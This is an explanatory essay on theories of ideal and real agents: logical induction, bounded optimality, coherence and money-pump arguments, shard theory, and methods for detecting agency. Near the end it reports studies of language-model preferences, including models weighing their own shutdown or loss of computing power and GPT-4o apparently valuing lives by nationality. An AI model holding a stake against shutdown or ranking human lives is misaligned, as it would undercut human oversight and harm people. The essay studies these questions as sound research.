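AIXI is uncertain about its environment but never about mathematics, whereas real reasoners are often uncertain about both. Someone may know exactly how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 is also certain of the digit.

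Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners who need time to think. They described it as a stock market. For every mathematical sentence there is a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and its price for a share is its probability for the sentence. A separate process, such as a computer that searches for proofs, publishes more theorems every day. Traders are programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged by the theorems published so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if

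no trader that can work out its strategy in polynomial time exploits the market.

Polynomial time means that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A reasoner that always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" fails this test. A trader can buy one share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof has appeared. A trader can also make money from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the published theorems show that at least one of two sentences is true, without showing which, and the reasoner sells shares in them at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) highlights this feature because without it the prices would only be forecasts of what mathematicians will prove.

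Many good reasoning properties follow from the standard. If a simple program generates an endless list of theorems that are hard to prove, a logical inductor learns to give them high probabilities long before the proofs appear. Otherwise, a trader who noticed the pattern could buy them cheaply. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, it learns to give about a 10% probability to a distant digit being 7. It also comes to trust its own future beliefs, which is useful to an agent that expects to change itself.

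To prove that a logical inductor exists, Garrabrant and colleagues built one:

1. They list every trader that works in polynomial time.
2. They give each trader a budget, and scale down any trade that could exceed it.
3. They combine the traders into a single firm, in which traders further down the list have less money. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
4. On day n, they look for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

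The firm's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader does.

The last step works only if suitable prices exist. For the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today", no price would balance the market if traders could buy whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required every trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, extends this to all the prices at once.

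A builder could write this program, but it would be useless to her because it finds prices by trying one set after another until one works, and its traders include every efficient strategy that anyone could write down, nearly all of them worthless. She also can't know how long to wait for good answers. Suppose she could calculate, for any theorem and any price below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem would always trade above that price. She could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence had a proof, she would find it, and if it had none, its price would eventually be too low for a theorem. But logicians have shown that no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so she can't calculate such days.

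Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compared their market-based algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, on which AIXI builds. Solomonoff's basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding those who predict well and penalising complexity is now common in practical machine learning. They hoped that someone would find similarly practical versions of their own algorithm, and that engineers could make a system reliable more easily if they could relate its shortcuts to an algorithm with proven properties. This hope is reasonable, but a proof about what happens in the limit does not carry over to a shortcut. The engineer would need another proof of how closely the shortcut approximates the algorithm, and how soon.

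Even an efficient logical inductor would not be an agent, because it doesn't choose actions or decide which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues also could not guarantee that a logical inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent needs such answers when it considers what would happen if it took an action it will not in fact take, as in the problem of the $5 and $10 notes.

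### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian started from the machine an agent runs on. They argued that artificial intelligence had taken perfect rationality as its ideal, which had opened a wide gap between theory and practice because no real program can be perfectly rational. For example, a chess program that works out the best move in every position is not a perfect player, because it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

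They distinguished an agent function, which specifies an action for every possible history of percepts, from an agent program, which runs on a particular machine and takes time to do so. Perfect rationality means having the best agent function. Often no program for the machine can produce that function, because the next percept arrives before the program has finished thinking. So Russell and Subramanian looked for the best program instead:

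l_opt = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, for which V(l, M, **E**) is highest.

**E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. V is the average utility of what happens when the program runs on M in those environments, so time spent computing lowers V only if the delay makes the results worse.

If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must be the best. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of these play legal chess, and one or more of those have the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian did not identify which programs these are.

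They did find the best program for a much simpler task. A machine in a post office reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for reading an address, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the time limit is fixed and known, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy minus its total time penalty.

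The answer is less obvious when the time limit is unpredictable. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in order of speed is also worth 0.25, because the 2-second procedure provides an early answer but delays the 5-second one, and the 7-second one never finishes in time. The most accurate procedure is therefore not the best choice, and explaining why requires a theory that takes the machine's speed into account.

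Of the three theories, only this one defines an ideal that the builder could run. It also gives her a clear procedure. She describes the environment, the machine and the utility function, proposes a way to construct the program, and proves that the result is the best. Psychologists have since used a similar idea, resource-rational analysis, to explain human behaviour.

But the definition doesn't help a builder find the best program. The theorems about mail sorting work because there are only a few procedures, and the builder already knows their speed and accuracy. For chess, finding the best of 2^(2^26) programs is far harder than playing a good game. The program would also be best only for that machine and those environments. A faster processor might need a completely different program, whereas one description of AIXI covers every environment. The best program could also be an unintelligible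 collection of tricks. Russell and Subramanian expected that the best procedure might be "neither elegant nor illuminating", which would disappoint anyone who hoped to understand intelligence by studying the ideal.

They tried to recover some generality with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant-factor differences in speed, as computer scientists often do when judging algorithms. They showed how to construct programs that meet this standard whatever the time pressure, and suggested using them as parts of larger systems. The builder still has to supply the environments and the utility function, and if either is wrong, the program will be optimized for the wrong problem.

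### Building an aligned system from theory

A builder who wanted to make an aligned AI directly from these theories would therefore also need a program that runs in a reasonable time and the right goals. AIXI takes its rewards as given, a logical inductor has no goals, and Russell and Subramanian left the utility function to the designer. Some researchers hoped further theory would fill these gaps. In 2023, MacDermott thought this hope had faded for lack of time, not because anyone had shown the method to be impossible.

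MIRI, where Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction, had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. It too said it changed course for lack of time. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the strategy MIRI had adopted in 2023. It would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue some research, probably at a lower priority. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added that the institute had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop.

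Later that year, Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the change, and that he had lost his job. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some. This judgement covered the whole field, including research unrelated to ideal agents, so it is weak evidence against any particular theory. It does show that after about a decade, the organisation most committed to research on ideal agents did not expect that research to produce a safe system in time.

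In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The ideas may well have had that influence, but changing how people discuss agents is a smaller achievement than making it possible to build one.

Research on ideal agents has continued on a smaller scale. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory behind AIXI to agents that are part of their world and share it with other agents, and its treatment of AIXI still includes the warning about bad priors. It is a mathematical framework, not a design for an aligned system. Developers in 2026 make their most capable systems by training neural networks, not by deriving them from a definition of the ideal agent. The theory could still be useful to them if trained systems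 resemble the ideal closely enough for its theorems to predict how those systems behave.

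## How far does the theory of ideal agents describe real ones?

Most real agents were not built to maximise expected utility. The usual argument for expecting them to resemble the ideal anyway extends one that economists make about markets. An agent that departs from the ideal wastes something, such as money, food or time, so it may correct itself, or evolution or a training process may favour less wasteful rivals. If this happens reliably, a theory of how agents should choose will also predict how successful agents do choose.

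### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, in each case strongly enough to pay a penny to swap. It has a cup of cocoa and 10p, and a dealer makes it three offers:

1. It pays 1p to swap the cocoa for coffee, leaving 9p.
2. It pays 1p to swap the coffee for tea, leaving 8p.
3. It pays 1p to swap the tea for cocoa, leaving 7p.

The agent has its original drink back and is 3p poorer, and the dealer can start again. This is a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because u(tea) would have to be greater than u(coffee), u(coffee) greater than u(cocoa), and u(cocoa) greater than u(tea).

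This pump only works on a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent knows that the dealer will make only these three offers and will leave as soon as the agent refuses one. It can see that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with cocoa. It prefers coffee to cocoa, so it refuses the second offer and ends with coffee and 9p, which it prefers to what it started with. Philosophers have designed other pumps for agents with foresight, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has one for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

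A coherence theorem says that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms, or that avoids certain losses, can be represented as maximising expected utility. AI safety researchers have often used such theorems to argue that any sufficiently advanced AI would look like an expected utility maximiser. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set out their argument like this:

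- Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
- So they can be represented as maximising expected utility.

People have objected that the conclusion says very little, and that the first premise is false.

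### Any behaviour maximises something

The first objection, from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), is that any agent can be described as maximising some utility function. We can list what the agent would do after every possible history of the world, then define a utility function that gives one point for each step at which it takes the listed action and no points for any other action. The agent scores a point at every step, so it maximises this function.

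A commenter pointed out that the definition needs a small repair so that the agent scores nothing more after it first departs from the list. Otherwise, an agent that would walk off a cliff at step 5 could score more by stepping back once and then collecting points for years. With that change, the construction works for a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. It also works for the tea drinker, if we allow the drinker to value going round in circles and paying to do so.

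If outcomes can be entire histories, any behaviour is consistent with maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was still useful to an agent that already has goals, because it explains how to pursue them under uncertainty. He agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorem.

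Few of his critics disputed the logic. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, called the argument sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence could matter by making goal-directed behaviour more likely, even if it did not make it certain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour and treats what coherent agents are likely to do as a separate question.

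The theorem regains its force if we restrict what the agent can care about. If the tea drinker's utility depends only on which drink it ends up with and how much money it has, paying 3p to get the same cocoa back is a loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended the argument in roughly this way. He wrote that almost any training environment that scores an AI on later results will penalize strategies that go round in circles, and that natural selection does the same to animals. We would then expect AIs and animals to behave as if they ranked their options, and most animals mostly do.

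One commenter replied that this argument has two parts: training or evolution produces agents that care about later outcomes, and such agents, if competent, choose coherently. Only the second part is mathematical. He imagined a classroom share-trading game in which the pupils don't care how much pretend money they finish with and only want to make the prices show funny numbers. Nobody would take the many easy profits available. Another commenter answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, so the few who wanted to make a profit would do most of the trading. That seems right for a market, where incoherent traders lose the means to trade, but it is less clear for a single AI with no rivals to take its money.

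### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objected to the first premise. He looked up the results that people cite as coherence theorems and found that none shows what the premise claims. Four of these results are below.

| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The agent can be represented as maximising expected utility |
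| Savage's theorem | Preferences satisfy a similar set of axioms, with no probabilities given | The same, with probabilities worked out from the preferences |
| Dutch book argument | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | If these violate the laws of probability, some set of bets makes it lose for certain |
| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities above zero |

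The first two don't involve losses, but the Dutch book argument does. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She would spend £1.20 and be certain to get back only £1. But this only shows that her beliefs are faulty, and doesn't constrain her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise, but it assumes completeness.

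Completeness says that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. An agent offered two things has to do something, but Thornley pointed out that it can lack a preference between them without being indifferent. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what he called a preferential gap. No utility function can represent your preferences then, because it would have to assign the two options either equal numbers, which would mean you were indifferent, or unequal ones, which would mean you preferred one.

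Can a dealer exploit the gap? Say you own the egg and a dollar. The dealer offers the album in exchange for both, and you might accept, since you don't prefer either side of the trade. He then offers the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, and again you might accept. You have lost a dollar for nothing. But your preferences never forced you to make either trade, and you can protect yourself by following a simple policy:

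if you have turned down an option, never choose anything you consider worse than it.

After giving up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This violates none of your preferences, because you never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proved that an agent can always follow the policy without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. *Let's look for coherence theorems* stated the disputed claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general.

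Other readers thought his title was wrong, because the theorems he listed are real and concern coherence. Their objection is about a name and doesn't defend the premise.

Wentworth had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can behave like a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. In the example, one member might care about money and the other about family. Both like an extra dollar, but they disagree about the album. Nobody can money-pump this committee, because trades that every member approved can't leave any of them worse off. Wentworth thought this description fits markets better than a single utility function does.

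He later found a reason to doubt that such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members can often gain by making a deal in advance. Suppose that the committee is about to receive one of two offers, each with a probability of one half:

- The first gives member X 3 units of utility and costs member Y 1 unit.
- The second costs X 1 unit and gives Y 3 units.

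If each member can veto, the committee refuses both offers and nobody gains. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit. Both should therefore agree, and the committee then acts as if it were maximising the sum of their utilities.

This restores some of the reason to move towards the ideal, but it does not restore the original argument. The members must be able to bind themselves to the agreement, and must do so before they know which offer is coming. If they know that only the first offer will come, Y has no reason to agree. So an agent that faces many uncertain choices and can keep its promises has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, but Thornley's agent, which knows all its trades in advance, may keep some of them.

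### Is agency a pipeline from "should" to "is"?

Garrabrant suggested a closer connection between the ideal and the real. In reply to Wentworth's claim that MIRI had mostly studied how to build agents, he said that it had been studying agency in general all along, and had used agents that search for proofs because it could prove things about them, not because it believed real agents worked that way. He also doubted whether the distinction between prescriptive (what decision theorists call normative) and descriptive understanding made sense, since one way to define agency is "as the pipeline from the prescriptive to the descriptive".

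On this definition, an agent is something that takes an action because it would be good for it to do. So if you know what an agent should do, you know a lot about what it will do. Garrabrant applied this to *E. coli*, which acts much as if it had searched for actions that would work well, even though its internal mechanism doesn't look like a search.

Wentworth answered that this view misses important properties of real agents. His first example was properties that come from broad optima. An optimum is a design that is better than all similar designs, and it is broad if many slightly different designs are nearly as good. For example, an organism's genes might work like a dial with 1,000 positions. Position 200 scores 100 points, but the positions around it score 50. Every position from 600 to 700 scores 95. An engineer who can set the dial exactly should choose position 200.

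Evolution copies the dial with errors. Suppose each copy is equally likely to land on the parent's position or any of the four nearest positions. The offspring of an organism at 200 then score (100 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 60 on average, while those of an organism at 650 all score 95. After a few generations, most of the population will be between 600 and 700. Training a neural network, which adjusts the network's numbers step by step, is similar in one respect: it is more likely to reach a good region if the region is large.

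An ideal agent has no reason to prefer a broad optimum to a narrow one with a higher score. Wentworth expected that breadth explains why evolved and trained systems tend to be modular, with parts that do fairly separate jobs. He admitted that the arguments for this were still informal. Selection theorems, which are meant to prove what any system that survives selection must be like, are one way to make such arguments exact.

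He also complained that the normative approach takes too much for granted. A researcher needs some idea of what optimisers and goals are to say how an optimiser should pursue its goals, but one who starts with how agents should act can easily skip those questions. He had not seen any important principle that someone starting from description would miss.

### A bet that selection favours

Wentworth's other example was the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to bet. Demski had argued that it isn't a principle of rational choice, and Wentworth replied that it still describes agents in suitable environments very well.

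Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. If she bets on heads and is right, she wins an amount equal to her stake, and otherwise she loses the stake. Each time she bets a fraction f of everything she has. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so her expected wealth after one bet is

0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

times what she had. This is highest when f is 1. A gambler who maximises expected wealth therefore bets everything, every time.

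In a long series of bets, though, about 60% will be wins and 40% losses. Her typical growth per bet is therefore the factor

g(f) = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4.

The three stakes below all start from £100, and the typical result assumes exactly 60 wins in 100 bets.

| Stake | Change in expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Expected wealth after 100 bets | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
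|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% | about £5,050 | about £750 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | about £1.4 million | about £3.30 |
| 100% | +20% | ruin at the first loss | about £8.3 billion | nothing |

The £8.3 billion is the average outcome for a gambler who wins an enormous fortune if the coin comes up heads 100 times in a row and ends up with nothing otherwise. The growth factor is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives the Kelly stake, f = 0.2.

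Suppose that a thousand gamblers stake different fractions of their money and all bet on the same tosses. After a few hundred tosses, those who stake about 20% will almost certainly hold nearly all the money. Someone who studied the richest gamblers would find that they staked similar fractions, and would not have predicted this by assuming that they maximise expected wealth. This would happen even if none of the gamblers knew the rule or wanted their money to grow quickly.

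The regularity depends on the environment. If every gambler has her own coin and the winners share their money among new gamblers who use the same stake, the total money of a large group that bets everything grows by about 20% per round, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Wentworth's "suitable environments" are therefore those where the same bad luck hits everyone who uses a strategy, as a drought hits a whole species.

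A defender of the pipeline can also point out that a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth should bet exactly 20%. Expected utility theory can therefore describe the survivors, given the right utility function. But we get that function only from the analysis of selection, because the normative theory doesn't favor one utility function over another.

### When maximising is too hard

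DragonGod, the forum writer who called normative research largely misguided, gave a more general reason to expect real agents to differ from the ideal. He argued against what he called strong coherence, the assumption that an intelligent system consistently pursues a fixed, final goal that a simple utility function could express. He thought that humans don't behave this way, that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that do, and that such behavior may even be unnatural for intelligent systems in our universe. He called this speculation and said he had low confidence in it.

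His main argument, like Russell and Subramanian's against perfect rationality, is that exact maximisation takes too long. Someone with 30 options at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 × 10^29 plans to compare, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need about 11 trillion years.

DragonGod used a distinction between direct and amortised optimisation that he credited to a writer called Beren. A direct optimiser works out at the moment of choice which action scores best, as AIXI does, and as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortised optimiser does most of its computation in training, then produces the kind of response that worked in similar situations. A chess master who sees a good move at a glance is relying on amortised optimisation. Real agents combine the two. A person may plan a trip from London to Edinburgh in detail without planning her life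 as a search for the best way to achieve a single goal.

Shard theory, the informal account of how training produces goals, is one possible explanation of such partial goals. When a baby gets a reward after drinking juice, whatever made it grab the juice in front of it becomes stronger. If it later turns round to drink juice it knows is behind it, the tendency to turn round becomes stronger too. After many such events, the baby has a set of habits, called a shard, that are connected to its picture of the world and together push it towards juice when it thinks of juice. Other rewards produce other shards, which are active in different circumstances. A person's values are the combined influence of whichever shards are active, so there may be no single ranking of outcomes that fits all of that person's choices.

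Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of rules of thumb. The complaint is partly justified, because shard theory gives no formula for which shards will form or how strong each will be, and an account in which any value can dominate in some context is hard to refute.

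The argument from computing is also weaker than it seems. It shows that real agents can't find the best plan by checking them all, but a rule of thumb that takes little computation can still produce coherent choices. Choosing by a memorised price list, for example, never leads to cycles and requires no calculation. Whether amortised agents are coherent depends on how their rules fit together, however much computation exact maximisation would take.

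It is also unclear whether a mixture of goals is stable. In a discussion on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, one participant suggested that a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals, but might pursue different ones in different contexts. The reply was that such a state is unstable. If an agent wants one thing on weekdays and another at weekends, its weekday self has a reason to stop its weekend self from undoing its work. This conflict arises only if at least one of the goals concerns the future beyond the context in which it is active, which shard theory allows but does not guarantee.

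### Changing the ideal to fit the mind

Another response to the computing problem, from cognitive scientists, is to include the time and effort of thinking in the ideal, as bounded optimality does. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths proposed explaining a mental process by asking which procedure would give a limited brain the best results after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it uses.

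An idea from Vul, Goodman and colleagues' *One and Done?* (2014) illustrates how it works. Suppose that a person chooses between two options by imagining how things might turn out, and that each imagined case favours the better option 70% of the time. If she imagines one case, she chooses correctly 70% of the time. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, she is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

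Suppose each case takes her one second to imagine and each choice takes four seconds to carry out. If she imagines one case per choice, she makes 12 choices a minute and gets 8.4 right. If she imagines three, she makes about 8.6 choices a minute and gets 6.7 right. She should therefore imagine only one case per choice.

She looks irrational to an observer who doesn't know about the time limit, because she chooses the worse option 30% of the time and, if she faces the same choice twice, contradicts herself 42% of the time. Her behaviour is at fault by a standard of expected utility that ignores limits on deliberation, but it is the best she can do by the resource-rational standard, which takes those limits into account.

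A theorist can excuse any behaviour by inventing a suitable penalty, just as Shah could make any behaviour optimal by inventing a suitable utility function, so the theory needs to predict how behaviour changes when the penalties change. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested one such prediction in a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. If people stop adjusting when more thought isn't worth the time, they should stay closer to the starting number when time is heavily penalised, and move further from it when mistakes are heavily penalised. The experiments found both effects.

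This answers part of DragonGod's argument. Exact maximisation is difficult, which is a good reason not to expect people to behave like AIXI, but they may still make good use of the brains they have. There is still a link between "should" and "is", but it is weaker, because the theorist now has to know the costs and the available procedures before she can say what the agent should do. Most of that knowledge has to come from studying real minds.

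### Do language models have coherent preferences?

DragonGod had asked for experiments testing whether systems become more coherent as they grow. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran one on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

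They then fitted a utility model to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model predicts that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and both variances are 1, for example, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This fitted more capable language models better. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, like the tea drinker's, was below 1%, compared with 25% if the models had answered by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility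 a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow, and that some of these value systems are disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on the person's country.

The design can't show whether the preferences are complete, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a gap in its preferences. If it chooses the egg half the time and the album half the time, the utility model records indifference. Thornley's test would be to add a dollar to one option and see whether the answers shift.

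In a related study of whether surveys can measure a model's values, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in a question's format could change the results a great deal. When the researchers revisited the comparison of lives in different countries and let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it usually did. Its apparent ranking of nationalities therefore came at least partly from being forced to choose.

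Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models make sensible trade-offs when the stakes change. They offered eight leading models choices involving things that might matter to an AI, such as losing computing power, being shut down or having free time, and varied how much of each was at stake. The size of the stakes had a statistically significant effect on the answers in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and type of choice, but only 5 showed what the researchers considered a meaningfully coherent preference. They found no sign of a trade-off in 26.

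These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently because it has learned from human writing which outcomes people consider better, and still not make consistent trade-offs. The low rates of cycles also don't show that the money-pump argument is right. Nobody traded with these models to exploit their cyclic preferences, so if their preferences became more coherent, something other than exploitation caused it.

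In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how coherently models behave by giving them the same task many times and separating consistent error from error that varied between attempts. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time isn't consistently pursuing any goal. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but less in others.

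By this measure, an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would still be incoherent if it often made mistakes in carrying out its plans. But the measure is closer to what we need to know to predict a real system's behaviour, and it gives little support to the idea that systems steadily become more like ideal agents as they become more capable.

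## How can a theory tell whether a system is an agent and what its goals are?

The experiments on language models' preferences treated a model's answers as choices and measured how consistent they were. A theory of real agents first has to identify the agents and their decisions. Most formal attempts to do this start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. When we take the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is made. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. He thought we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

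*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground" does, because the stone's supposed goal doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants to keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the neural network that suggests Go moves in DeepMind's AlphaGo. This network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. The short description is useful only to an observer who can work out which moves are likely to win, so whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the observer.

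Whether a system counts as an agent may also depend on what the observer wants to know. Hallgren gives the example of a slime mould, a single cell that has no nervous system but can find the shortest route through a maze to food. Control theorists model it with equations for the amount of protoplasm in each of its tubes, which work well in familiar conditions. Developmental biologists model it as pursuing goals, which works better when the mould meets something new.

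The intentional stance uses a normative model descriptively, since predicting what a rational agent will do requires a theory of what it should do. But Dennett's account is informal and doesn't specify how much better the predictions have to be, or how to compare them.

### Two explanations of the same path

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing statistical hypotheses. A device follows a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs. An agent chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. An observer who has recorded a system's inputs and outputs compares the hypotheses like this:

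1. For each rule she considers possible, she calculates how probable it makes the recorded outputs. She averages these probabilities, giving each rule a weight, and calls the result D.
2. For each goal she considers possible, she works out the best actions and assumes that an agent with this goal usually takes them but sometimes makes a mistake. She again calculates how probable this makes the recorded outputs, and calls the weighted average G.
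3. She starts with even odds that the system is an agent, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. A device could choose its next move based only on its last move and what was in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 3 × 10^14 different rules.

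The scores below are the negative logarithms of D and G, so the lower score belongs to the better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
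| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The moves in the first row are about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9%. The second row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is evidence of a goal. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis was much more probable.

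The result in the third row depends on letting agents switch goals. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1 and the observer favors the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed a small probability of switching goals at each step.

The last row shows a weakness of the method, which can assign a high probability to one of two explanations even when both are bad. It gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device, but an observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis.

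These experiments were easy because the observer knew the map and had only four goals to consider. In the general version, she considers every computable rule and every computable goal, and gives more weight to the shorter ones, as AIXI does with environments. But "find the best move for this goal" is a short program, and any program that turns inputs into outputs is a device. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, with a program longer by only a small fixed amount, so the system's behaviour can never favour the agent hypothesis by much. Orseau and colleagues considered penalising devices that take a long time to compute. This could make everything look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the computation that planning takes, so they suggested penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. The answer then depends on the size of these penalties,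 which the observer can't learn from the system's behaviour.

### Would the system act differently if the world worked differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that a method like this uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water, but the rock would not grow to fit a wider pipe. By contrast, a company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money.

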